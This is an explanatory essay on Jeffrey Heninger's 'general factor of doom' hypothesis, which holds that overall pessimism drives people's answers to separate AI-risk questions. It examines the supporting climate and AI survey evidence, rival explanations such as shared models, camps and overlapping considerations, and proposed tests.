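# "Against a General Factor of Doom": Jeffrey Heninger's argument for judging AI risk questions separately

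## What Heninger argued and what evidence the post gave

People who work on AI safety use "p(doom)" as shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The exact outcome varies between speakers and surveys. The estimate depends on sub-questions such as how soon very capable AI will arrive, how hard it is to make it do what its developers intend, and whether governments can enforce rules on the companies that build it.

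In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) suggested that many people reason in the wrong order, starting with an overall sense of how bad things look and letting it settle their answers to the specific questions. Heninger called this sense a "general factor of doom". The post is short, and Heninger offers the idea as a guess.

The post appeared on the website of AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the likely effects of human-level AI. The group's own method is close to what Heninger recommends. Grace (2022), a co-founder, describes its pages as trees, with big decision-relevant questions at the root and small tractable ones at the leaves. A month after the post, Stewart and Grace (2022) reported that the group was hiring Heninger as a research analyst. Heninger now manages research at MATS, an AI safety research programme. According to the MATS profile *Jeffrey Heninger*,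 Heninger trained in physics, mainly plasma physics and chaos theory, and later studied how societies reacted to earlier technologies.

### The survey of climate experts

Heninger's argument starts outside AI, with geoengineering, which is deliberate intervention in the climate to counter the effects of warming. In *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change impacts*, Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger (2019) asked experts for their views on geoengineering, focusing on methods that reflect sunlight back into space. Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019) reports a sample of 723 people from 153 countries. About seven in ten came from the UN climate negotiations, and the rest were scientists from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate.

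Respondents rated how climate change would affect living conditions by 2100, once for the world and once for their home country, on a scale from "very negative" to "positive". They also said how confident they were in the emission pledges that governments were then preparing. Three questions concerned geoengineering: how important it is to include it in climate negotiations, whether more investment should go into research on it, and whether the respondent would favour large-scale deployment in an emergency, when it had become too late for conventional measures to prevent a catastrophe.

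The table shows the share of respondents in favour on each question, and how many percentage points that share changes when respondents expect "very negative" consequences. The changes come from a regression that includes both expectations, other answers and personal characteristics.

| Question | In favour | Expects very negative effects worldwide | Expects very negative effects at home |
|---|---|---|---|
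| Include geoengineering in negotiations | 45% | −16 | +11 |
| Invest more in research | 53% | −19 | +25 |
| Deploy it at scale in an emergency | 64% | −9 | +11 |

People who expected severe damage to the world were less willing to support geoengineering, while those who expected severe damage to their own country were more willing. However, the global effect on emergency deployment is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The home-country effect on negotiations shrinks to 6 points and loses significance once Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger adjust for national income, though the effect on research stays at 18 points. Among the IPCC scientists alone, a much smaller group, the global effect has the same sign but is never significant. Support for research was also about 16 points lower for each step down a four-point scale of confidence in the pledges.

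Dannenberg, in *The future of geoengineering*, recalls that the global result surprised the researchers too. They had expected experts disillusioned with current efforts to be more open to alternatives, but they found that pattern only when they looked at damage at home. They also checked whether experts were extrapolating from governance that works better at home than internationally, but found no clear pattern.

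Heninger quotes only the global result and calls it backwards. Heninger proposes that each expert has a p(doom) for climate change, or a vaguer feeling of "doominess", and that the experts' stated beliefs are "mostly just expressions of their p(Doom)". Heninger does not know where the feeling comes from, but suggests it might start from hard thought about one question or from a generally optimistic or pessimistic temperament.

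A statistician would write this guess as a one-factor model. Score every answer so that higher means gloomier, and let *D* stand for a person's overall gloom. Then

answer to question *i* = *aᵢ* × *D* + *eᵢ*

where *aᵢ* is the weight of gloom in that answer and *eᵢ* is the part peculiar to the question. If *D* and every answer have a variance of one, and the peculiar parts are unrelated to *D* and to each other, the correlation between the answers to questions *i* and *k* is simply *aᵢ* × *aₖ*. Weights of 0.8 give a correlation of 0.64. Weights of 0.3 give 0.09, which nobody would notice by eye. "Mostly just expressions" implies weights near the top of the range.

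The home-country result does not fit such a model. If expected damage to the world and expected damage at home both reflected the same gloom, they should affect support for geoengineering in the same direction, but they affect it in opposite directions. Support was also higher among respondents from countries that economists project will lose more income to warming, and those projections don't depend on a respondent's mood. Gloom might still play some part alongside national interest, but it cannot fully explain these answers.

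### Objections to the climate example

Readers of Heninger's post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, had other explanations. "Ape in the coat" argued that experts who find current efforts inadequate usually already favor deeper emissions cuts, and that geoengineering competes with those cuts because the better it works, the less urgent they become. Another reader, "sanxiyn", replied that no single policy solves climate change, so geoengineering and emissions cuts ought to complement each other. Ape in the coat answered that the two approaches compete as wholes, however many policies each contains.

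Other surveys of experts make the competition story plausible. *Do climate engineering experts display moral hazard behaviour* (Merk, Poenitzsch and Rehdanz, 2018) found that all the experts surveyed ranked emission cuts above geoengineering. In a *New Scientist* poll of 120 IPCC contributors, reproduced by SRM360, 68% listed reduced support for cutting emissions among the most serious risks of reflecting sunlight. More listed unknown consequences (80%) or environmental ones (74%), so a pessimistic expert could oppose it for those reasons instead. *Determining our climate policy future* summarises a reasonable argument on the other side, that delay in cutting emissions is itself a reason to pursue every option.

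Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger's figures give mixed evidence on whether people oppose geoengineering because it competes with conventional measures. Support was highest, and global pessimism mattered least, on the emergency question, which was worded so that conventional measures had already failed. That is what one would expect if competition drives the opposition. But respondents who thought it important to negotiate over emission targets and other conventional items were also more likely to want geoengineering on the agenda, though some of that may come from people who tick "important" for everything.

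"Lao Mein", who labelled the comment about 30% sophistry, raised the simpler objection that opposing a measure differs from thinking it will fail. An expert might oppose geoengineering because it looks workable and would reduce pressure on polluters. Whether or not experts have that motive, the objection seems right about the data. A general factor of doom is supposed to explain forecasts, but the three questions were about what respondents wanted done, not whether geoengineering would work.

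Heninger proposes a better test, which nobody had run. People would answer four climate questions with no obvious connection to one another: how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming, how many people a 50 cm rise in sea level would displace, how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040, and how plants would grow if particles in the stratosphere scattered 2% of incoming sunlight. If the answers to all four correlated, that would be evidence for a general factor.

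### Nine questions about AI

Heninger then wonders whether the same thing happens in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The post lists nine sub-questions:

1. How long will it be until someone develops AGI? AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work, and people in the field call their estimates of the wait "timelines".
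2. How hard will the takeoff be? Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It is hard, or fast, if it happens abruptly, and slow if it happens by degrees.
3. How fragile are good values? If an AI held an ethical system slightly different from a good one, would the results be nearly as good or far worse?
4. How hard is teaching values to an AI?
5. How hard is it to build a corrigible AGI, meaning one that is willing to let people correct it, change it or shut it down?
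6. Will simple failures of alignment come before catastrophic ones? Early small failures could serve as warnings.
7. How likely is human extinction if nobody finds a way to align such systems?
8. How hard is it to design good governance for research that makes AI more capable?
9. How hard is it to put that governance into practice and enforce it?

The gloomy answers are soon, abrupt, fragile, hard, hard, no, very likely, hard and hard. Someone with a strong general factor of doom would give most of these answers, and someone with the opposite temperament would give almost none.

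People's answers to two of these questions can be correlated, meaning that those who are gloomy on one tend to be gloomy on the other. This is different from dependence between the events themselves, where one event happening changes the probability of another, whatever anyone believes. Questions 2 and 9 plausibly concern dependent events, because an abrupt takeoff would leave governments less time to enforce anything, and a thoughtful person's answers should reflect that. In the climate list, by contrast, how far the monsoon weakens per degree has no bearing on American emissions in 2040, so any correlation between people's answers to those two questions comes from the people themselves or from what they have read.

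Heninger accepts that some pairs ought to correlate, but says people would disagree about which. On Heninger's reading, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks short timelines and fast takeoff are negatively correlated. Someone else might sort the list into "AGI is simple" and "aligning things is hard", and expect correlations within each group but none between them. Someone who thinks an AGI will resemble people might expect aligning an AI to be about as hard as aligning a government, while someone who thinks it will be nothing like people might expect teaching it good values to be much harder. Given these competing arguments, Heninger says, a correlation across the whole list would be surprising and would suggest a general factor behind it. Heninger relates the idea to the halo effect, mood affiliation and suspicious convergence, but considers it more specific than the first two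 and less emotional, since the people involved have detailed arguments for their pessimism or optimism.

### Two weak checks

Heninger reports a "vague impression" that many people's answers to questions about AI risk correlate, but writes, "I don't have any good evidence for this." The post includes two quick checks, but Heninger does not rely on either.

One check used AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and received 738 responses, some of them partial. In place of AGI the questionnaire used "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which exists once unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Heninger looked at three pairs of answers:

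- the chance that technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, against the year by which the respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing;
- the chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, against the chance of HLMI within 20 years;
- the chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", against the chance of HLMI within 10 years.

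None of the three looked correlated. Heninger gives no coefficients and thinks the result is probably irrelevant, because the respondents were machine learning researchers and the guess is about AI safety researchers. Heninger also could not tell whether the machine learning researchers were using several detailed models of the future or lacked "even a simple model".

The check is weak evidence for other reasons too. All three pairs include a timeline question, so the check doesn't test whether answers about, say, corrigibility and governance are correlated. Two of the pairs compare timelines with the speed of what follows, and Christiano, as Heninger reads him, expects these to correlate in the opposite direction from the one a gloomy mood would produce. The two effects could cancel out and leave no visible correlation.

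The data were also thin and noisy. AI Impacts gave each participant a random subset of the questions and asked the timeline question in two forms, one for years and one for probabilities, so Heninger could compare two answers only among people who had received both questions. The median answer to the extinction question in the third pair was 10%, while the median for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind was 5%, even though the narrower event cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, and AI Impacts suggests chance variation or a common error of judgement as the cause. Random error in answers weakens any correlation between them, so someone glancing at the data could easily miss a real general factor of modest strength.

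The other check gave the opposite result. Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, had shared a graph on Twitter that plotted people's views on two questions against each other. It was most likely one of the charts that *A richly interactive AGI alignment chart* describes, which placed well-known people according to "AGI when?" and "AGI safe?". Heninger saw some correlation in the graph and two clusters with few people between them, as if most people's p(doom) were close to 0 or 1. But the graph came with a warning that it was "wildly out-of-date and chock full of huge outrageous errors", and Heninger does not consider it strong evidence even if it is accurate.

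A chart of people's answers to two questions yields only one correlation, and a one-factor model can reproduce any single correlation with suitable weights. A direct argument from one answer to the other could also produce the correlation, such as the argument that an early AGI leaves less time to make it safe. The model can usually fit three questions too, and it needs at least four to make predictions that could turn out false. Charts of this kind also tend to contain guesses. The maker of the interactive version placed some people by "crude guestimates", and a reader objected that these could mislead. When one person guesses many others' positions, part of the correlation may come from how that person guesses.

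Heninger therefore proposes a proper survey of AI safety researchers, with more than two questions, to see how closely all the responses correlate. Heninger says only that it is plausible the survey would find a general factor. An earlier survey of this community, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, drew 44 replies from about 117 people, but asked only two questions, both about the level of existential risk. Heninger would also like to know whether people who are gloomy about one field are gloomy about others, and suggests public health as a good field to look at.

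### Answering the questions first

Heninger recommends reversing the order he suspects people follow. They would first answer each specific question independently, then combine the answers into several plausible paths the future might take, and only then use those paths to arrive at p(doom). Heninger concedes that this is harder than consulting an overall feeling and would not be surprised if few people did it. The post gives no method for weighting the paths against one another.

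"Independently" here means judging each question on its own evidence. Someone asking how hard it is to enforce rules on AI research would look at how governments have enforced rules on other technologies, without considering their p(doom). The events themselves can still depend on each other, and the second step includes this dependence. For example, a path with an abrupt takeoff can have a lower chance of successful enforcement than a path with a slow one.

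In a footnote, Heninger suggests an exercise for anyone whose imagined futures all look alike. The person picks the gloomy or the hopeful answer to each of the nine questions at random, then tries to write a plausible story of AI development that fits the result. Only two of the 512 possible combinations are entirely gloomy or entirely hopeful. For example, the draw might give an early AGI, a slow takeoff, systems that are hard to correct, small failures before large ones, and rules that are easy to design but hard to enforce. That world is fairly easy to imagine. For several years AI systems resist correction in visible and fairly harmless ways, and every government knows what rule it wants, but none can make the companies obey it. A story like this shows that a mixed future is conceivable, but not how probable it is, and some of the 512 combinations may make no sense.

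Heninger expects real crises to be mixed, "surprisingly doomy in some ways and surprisingly tractable in others", and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. Designing a good vaccine took only two days, which was far better than Heninger had expected, but public health agencies were more willing than expected to follow political considerations instead of reasoning about probabilities. A forecaster who was equally pessimistic about everything would have got at least one of these wrong. The pandemic is a single case, chosen with hindsight, and it concerns how events turned out, so it cannot show how AI safety researchers arrive at their answers.

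## Why answers to different questions move together

If someone ran Heninger's survey and found that pessimistic answers to different questions were correlated, a general factor of doom would be one of several possible explanations. Some of the others involve no mistake in reasoning.

### What a one-factor model can settle

In the one-factor model, two answers are correlated only because both depend on the hidden factor *D*. The weight of *D* in each answer is called its loading, and the correlation between two answers is the product of their loadings.

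Four questions are enough to test the rule that the correlation between two questions equals the product of their loadings. If the rule holds, the correlation between questions 1 and 2 times the correlation between questions 3 and 4 equals the product of all four loadings, and the other two ways of pairing the questions give the same number. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the three pairings give 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56, which all equal 0.3024. Heninger's nine questions have 36 correlations, which the model must reproduce from nine loadings. It could not do so if the answers fell into two separate blocks, such as "AGI is simple" and "aligning things is hard".

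Even a perfect fit would not show what *D* is. It could be a mood, a theory of how AI will develop, or membership of a group. A perfect fit also would not show which belief came first. If someone follows Heninger's advice and builds p(doom) from nine separate judgements, their p(doom) will reflect all nine. A survey should therefore test the correlations among the sub-questions and leave out p(doom).

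### An overall impression that colours each answer

Heninger compares the general factor with three known biases. The halo effect occurs when one good belief about a person or brand leads someone to assume other good things about them. For example, someone who finds a colleague charming may assume that the colleague is competent. The "horns effect" is the same error with a bad belief.

In Marginal Revolution's *The fallacy of mood affiliation* (2011), the economist Tyler Cowen, who named the fallacy, describes people who first choose a mood and then find views to match it. In debates about economic growth, he says, the mood is often optimism or pessimism itself, and a set of "ought-to-be-independent views" follows from it. Heninger describes the fallacy more narrowly, as responding to an argument according to its effect on the mood around an issue. Cowen's version is very close to a general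 factor of doom. Heninger also distinguishes the two because AI pessimists and optimists have detailed arguments, but people can collect such arguments after they have settled on a mood.

Gregory Lewis's idea of "suspicious convergence" concerns beliefs that stay the same when someone's worldview changes. For example, an opera patron who donates for the sake of the arts might come to believe that human welfare matters more, then conclude that opera happens to be the best way to improve human welfare too. Heninger is worried instead about beliefs within one worldview that agree more than they should.

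A mood can also be a reasonable response to evidence. A reply to Cowen at Econlib agrees that mood affiliation is pervasive but points out that only some moods are signs of error.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize after pioneering work on neural networks, attributed the difference between AI optimists and pessimists to disposition and mood. He said his own worry about existential risk came from being "mildly depressed". This is only a remark, and people are often wrong about why they believe things.

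Experiments give better evidence that an overall impression can shape specific judgements. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) asked why people who consider a technology risky also tend to consider it useless. They argue that risk and benefit probably go together in reality, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. They suggest that people derive both judgements from their general feeling about the technology, a shortcut they call the affect heuristic.

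In one experiment, a little over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology. Depending on the group, all three texts described only high risks, only low risks, only high benefits or only low benefits. The text on the high benefits of nuclear power, for example, described independence from oil imports and the ability to meet growing demand, without mentioning safety. The students then rated the risks and benefits again.

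Students who read only about high benefits lowered their average risk rating for all three technologies. Information about risk had a similar effect on judgements of benefit. After reading that nuclear power was safe, students lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised its average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. But when students read that benefits were low, their risk ratings for nuclear power and food preservatives did not rise as predicted. In individual responses, the texts changed the intended rating in only half of 657 cases. In that half, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and otherwise did not change.

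Finucane and colleagues also asked 54 students in Western Australia to rate 23 activities and technologies, and gave half of them about five seconds for each rating. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit averaged −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among those with no time limit. If the shortcut weakens this much when people have time to think, it may be weaker still among researchers who have thought about AI for years.

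Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with the texts on 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high benefits lowered the average risk rating by 0.62 points, but reading about low benefits again did not raise it. Information about risks had larger effects on benefit ratings. Reading about high risks lowered them by about one point, and reading about low risks raised them by about three quarters of a point. Efendic and colleagues caution that neither experiment shows that feelings caused the changes. A participant might instead infer, for example, that a very useful industry can afford good safety equipment.

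### A shared model of the future

People can also give correlated answers because the events depend on each other. In the comments on Heninger's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, sympathised with Heninger's point but wrote that timelines, takeoff and p(doom) "really should be heavily correlated". An early AGI leaves the world less time to prepare, and an abrupt takeoff leaves less time to react and correct mistakes. Kokotajlo was surprised that people's views on the three were not more correlated.

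Heninger cites Paul Christiano as someone who expects short timelines and fast takeoff to be negatively correlated. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. For that to happen, AI systems weaker than AGI must already be very useful. They would speed up AI research and draw more money and people into the field, so AGI would arrive sooner than if those earlier systems had been nearly useless.

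*For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* explains that this argument holds the difficulty of building AGI fixed. Suppose AGI needs 20 units of research and people complete one unit a year. They need 20 years without help from AI, but only 15 if AI systems double the pace after ten years, so a gradual takeoff brings AGI forward. But people disagree about how much research AGI needs. Someone who thinks it needs only five units expects AGI in five years, before weaker systems have had time to change the economy, and so expects an abrupt takeoff. Someone who thinks AGI is very hard expects slow progress throughout and a late arrival. So when people differ about difficulty, those who expect AGI sooner also expect a faster takeoff, even if Christiano's effect is real.

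Kokotajlo gave much the same answer in the comments. He accepted that slow takeoff speeds up research but thought the effect was too weak to reverse the overall correlation. He also thought he remembered Christiano agreeing that AGI by 2030 would probably mean a very fast takeoff. Other readers doubted that Christiano's effect always holds, even for a fixed difficulty. For example, if investors are already spending as much on AI as researchers can use, more enthusiasm will not make AGI arrive sooner.

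If Kokotajlo is right, a gloomy mood and a sensible model of AI both push answers about timelines and takeoff in the same direction. Opposing effects that cancel out are then a less plausible reason why Heninger found no correlation in his check of machine learning researchers, though the thin and noisy data could still explain it.

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, extended the defence to most of Heninger's list. Gao wrote that his own answers correlate because they come from one underlying model, and many of the nine questions probe that model in different ways. A combination of answers can be incoherent even if there are separate arguments about each question. Gao also expects a community that is good at finding the truth to agree on most questions and be left with only a few cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger issue. If only one crux remained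 and several other answers depended on it, survey results would look exactly like a general factor.

Gao's own answers are mixed. Six are gloomy: AGI will probably come soon, takeoff will probably be fast, values are fragile, corrigibility is hard, extinction is more than 90% likely if nobody solves alignment, and governance is hard to enforce. The other three are hopeful. Gao does not expect it to be hard to teach an AI a value system, thinks simple failures will come before catastrophic ones, and considers it relatively easy to design good governance if enforcement is left aside. But he gives none of these hopeful answers much weight. He considers teaching values irrelevant to how he expects things to go wrong, thinks early failures won't change enough minds, and sees little reason to separate design from enforcement. Some questions do matter more than others, though a critic could also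 suspect that Gao would reach the same conclusion whatever the good news. We can't tell from one person's answers which explanation is right.

Richard Korzekwa, who worked at AI Impacts, separated the gloomy beliefs that one model explains from those it does not. The model is that current research will lead to AGI by default, and with little warning. Someone who believes this has good reason to expect short timelines, a fast takeoff, a hard alignment problem, severe consequences if the first attempt fails, and difficulty in coordinating a response. But Korzekwa listed four other beliefs that people with this outlook often hold and that do not obviously follow from it:

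- "Warning shots", meaning smaller failures that alert people to the danger, will not improve anyone's behaviour at all.
- Someone will put large resources into building AGI even if others make a serious effort to prevent it.
- Narrow AI, which handles only particular kinds of task, has almost no strategic importance.
- The cost of computing power will keep falling at about its current rate.

The view that it is hard to align anything, including institutions and whole civilisations, could explain part of this list. Korzekwa accepted a weak form of that view but still found the case for strong correlations "iffy". Kokotajlo largely agreed. He wrote that the four beliefs should in theory correlate only mildly with views on timelines and takeoff, and that measuring the actual correlation would help show how much bias there is.

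This improves on Heninger's proposal because it compares the correlation in a survey with the correlation a reasonable model would produce, while Heninger treats any correlation across the whole list as suspicious. But it is hard to agree on the baseline. For instance, cheaper computing power is a reason to expect AGI sooner, so Korzekwa's fourth belief has an obvious link to timelines. Pessimism about warning shots seems a better test.

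### Camps and selection

Answers can also correlate because people take their opinions from a group. Political scientists call it ideological sorting when opinions that could be held in any combination settle into opposing bundles. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes two such bundles in the debate about AI. According to the stereotypes, the "Alignment" camp worries mainly about extinction, regards the problem as technical, and thinks developers have some control over the future, which geopolitics and economics also partly determine. The "Ethics" camp worries about present social harms, regards the problem as social, and thinks developers have a great deal of control. Someone could easily fear extinction and also think developers have a great deal of control, but no one who adopts either bundle whole will hold both views.

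Bristow and colleagues reject the stereotypes they describe, because the camps overlap and disagree internally, and many people belong to neither. They also say that disagreement about how likely AI agents are to escape human control contributes to many of the camps' other differences. Different expectations about the future therefore explain some of the pattern, and social pressure need not explain all of it. Fisher and Severini similarly trace the dispute over whether AGI will transform society to non-technical assumptions, such as whether technological progress keeps accelerating over the long run. A person's view of history could then determine several of their answers about AI.

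Camps can make answers correlate across a whole sample even if the answers are unrelated within each camp. Suppose two camps are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other give the gloomy answer to each of two questions. If the two answers are unrelated within each camp, their correlation in the combined sample is 0.36. Heninger saw two clusters in the graph that Rob Bensinger shared, which is what one would expect from such a mixture, though other causes could also produce them.

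Selection into the field can have the opposite effect, lowering the correlations between researchers' answers. If people become AI safety researchers only when their total worry is high enough, those who are relaxed about timelines must be worried about something else. A survey of researchers could therefore miss a general factor that exists among everyone who has thought about the subject.

"Ape in the coat", one of the readers who objected to the climate example, suggested another influence in the same direction. The reader thought that many people in AI safety prefer that researchers solve the technical problem, and are therefore pessimistic about alternatives such as regulation. Such people would be hopeful about alignment and gloomy about governance.

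### Overlapping considerations

Correlated answers do not need a single cause. Psychologists had this argument about intelligence a century ago. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman explained this by treating each score as the sum of a general factor and a factor specific to the test. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) recounts that Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require this interpretation. Thomson supposed instead that the mind has many small, unrelated elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a sample of them.

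The same reasoning applies to opinions about AI. Suppose 1,000 considerations bear on the risk, such as how competent governments are or how much engineers understand about the systems they build. Each person is pessimistic about some and optimistic about others, and their view on one doesn't predict their view on any other. The answer to each question depends on 500 of these considerations, chosen at random. Any two questions then share about 250, half of what each depends on, so the answers correlate at about 0.5. This correlation appears even though people judge every consideration on its merits, with no overall mood or overarching theory shaping their answers.

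More generally, if one question draws on a fraction *p* of the pool and another on a fraction *q*, their answers correlate at about √*p* × √*q*. As in the one-factor model, the correlation is a product of two numbers, one for each question. A statistician who fitted that model to the answers would therefore see a general factor that does not exist, with a loading of about 0.71 for every question that draws on half the pool. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) concludes that correlations alone cannot distinguish the two accounts. *Measuring mental capacity* also finds them statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain.

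Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson's model merely restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point, and notes that Thomson never claimed it accurately described the mind. But the model doesn't have to be accurate to show that a one-factor pattern can arise without a single cause.

A better reason to be careful about applying the calculation to AI is its assumption that a consideration that makes someone gloomier about one question also makes them gloomier about every other question it affects. This is plausible for mental tests, where an extra ability rarely hurts, but it often fails for AI. Someone who thinks AI companies are very competent might give the gloomy answer that AGI will come sooner, but also the hopeful answer that the companies will succeed in teaching it good values. If shared considerations push answers in opposite directions as often as in the same direction, the correlation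 disappears. Shared considerations could easily explain a correlation between the two governance questions, but they are a weaker explanation for correlations across all nine.

### Telling the causes apart

Heninger's test used questions with no plausible link, such as the strength of the Asian monsoon and future American emissions. For AI, the safest approach would be to pair a question about AI with one from another field, because someone can usually find a connection between two AI questions. For instance, researchers could ask how hard it is to build a corrigible AGI and how quickly health agencies would approve a vaccine in the next pandemic. They could also calculate the correlations within each camp, to remove the effect of mixing groups.

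An experiment would provide stronger evidence. Following Finucane and colleagues, researchers could ask participants all the questions, give a random half of them new evidence about only one question, and then ask all the questions again. For example, evidence about how well governments have enforced rules on other technologies should change answers about enforcing rules on AI, but it has little bearing on how hard it is to teach values to a machine. The table shows roughly what results to expect from each cause.

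| Cause | Answers to questions with no plausible link | After evidence changes one belief |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mood | Correlate | Unlinked answers change too |
| Shared model | Do not correlate | Only the answers that the model links change |
| Camps | Correlate across the sample, but much less within a camp | Unlinked answers mostly stay the same |
| Overlapping considerations | Do not correlate, if the questions share no considerations | Only answers that use the same evidence change |

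Even this experiment would have difficulty separating a shared model from overlapping considerations, but neither is a bias, so it could still test Heninger's guess. Finding enough participants would be difficult, since Efendic and colleagues calculated that they needed 147 people in each of four groups, and the earlier survey of AI safety researchers received only 44 replies. Specialists who already know the evidence may also be harder to persuade than students reading about food preservatives, and if the text does not change the belief it targets, researchers can learn nothing from the other answers.

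## What surveys and forecasting studies have measured

Nobody appears to have published the survey of AI safety researchers that Heninger proposed. Rob Bensinger's two-question survey of this community in 2021 is now mainly of historical interest, and it can't show whether people who expect an abrupt takeoff also expect weak governance. Later studies included more questions, but they had different participants or covered topics other than those on Heninger's list.

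### Worry among the American public

The clearest single factor appears in a survey of people who mostly do not work on AI. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes studies and tools about reasoning, asked 403 people in the United States to rate their concern about 16 possible harms from AI, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). *Study Report*, by Travis M., lists the harms, which include low-quality content, job losses, weaponised drones, superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems.

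All 120 pairs of ratings correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48. A factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities that could explain a set of correlations, found one dominant factor that explained about 50% of the variance. Travis M. infers that people have an overall level of concern about AI.

The 0.48 and the 50% are nearly the same fact. Suppose each rating has a variance of one and every pair correlates at *r*. The first factor then weights all 16 ratings equally, and its share of the total variance is

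(1 + 15*r*) / 16

because each rating counts once for itself and *r* times for each of the other 15. With *r* at 0.48 the share is 8.2/16, or about 51%. If the ratings were unrelated, it would be 1/16, or about 6%. Anyone who knew the average correlation could therefore have predicted the size of the factor. Whether one factor is enough depends on how closely 16 loadings can reproduce all 120 correlations, and the factor's share does not reveal that.

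Some of the correlation may come from how people use rating scales. Higher numbers meant more concern on every item, so someone who tends to pick high numbers would look worried about everything. If that habit accounted for a quarter of the variance in each rating, it would produce a correlation of 0.25 between every pair of items, even among people with no general worry about AI.

Concern is also different from probability. Someone can be sure that AI will produce a lot of low-quality content without minding much, or be extremely concerned about superintelligence while giving disaster a 2% chance. Only ten of the participants described themselves as AI experts, so the survey is a poor guide to what researchers think.

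### Beliefs among AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, who rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

The answers formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people agreed that future AI systems will be tools without their own goals, that claims of catastrophic risk are overstated, and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, they agreed that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If people who accept one cluster's claims tend to reject the other's,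 as Field's description implies, the clusters could be opposite ends of a single scale.

Several of the statements overlap in meaning, so answers to them would correlate under almost any theory. For example, "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" is close to the opposite of saying that researchers should be concerned about them. Still, 43% agreed with the first and 77% with the second, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. The correlations may also be weak, because Field's diagram links any two answers that correlate at 0.25 or more, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

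The belief that some AI systems may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters in its own right, was mostly outside the clusters and correlated little with respondents' other beliefs. So these experts' answers did not all come from one attitude to AI. But neither answer to that question is clearly gloomy, so Heninger's guess makes no prediction about it. In Clearer Thinking's survey, concern about AI suffering did correlate with every other concern. Rating habits could explain part of the difference between the surveys, because Field mixed statements for and against AI safety, and someone who agreed with all of them would not look consistently gloomy.

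Field also found that people with "tool" beliefs wanted AGI sooner. Field asked when people *should* build AGI, which is different from timelines in Heninger's sense. Anyone who expects AGI to be uncontrollable has an obvious reason to want it later.

Reading may explain some of the clustering. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. People could pick up several gloomy beliefs from the same literature, or they could read it because they were already worried.

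Field tried to change people's minds by giving each participant one of four short texts and then presenting the nine statements again. The answers barely changed, and Field could not establish that any of the texts had an effect. The texts made broad arguments instead of supplying evidence about one belief, so the experiment was not well suited to distinguishing a mood from a shared model.

The survey included very few of the people Heninger was writing about. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Every average Field gives for this group is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the group had seven members.

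### Forecasts about different dangers

The best evidence on whether pessimism about one field goes with pessimism about others comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in particular risks or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They estimated the probability of catastrophe and of human extinction from AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and tried to persuade one another.

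The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes the estimates as "highly correlated across topics". People who gave higher probabilities for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks. The announcement gives no coefficients, so "highly" could mean 0.4 or 0.8. Still, the probabilities covered different fields and came from people who had spent months on the questions. Of the results so far, this one gives Heninger the most support.

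A few things other than gloom could have produced the correlation. One is that the sample combined experts with superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war in percentage points, but one reader of the announcement noted that the experts' median for nuclear extinction was 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. If experts give higher numbers on every topic, that alone would make the topics correlate. Separate coefficients for the two groups would help settle this.

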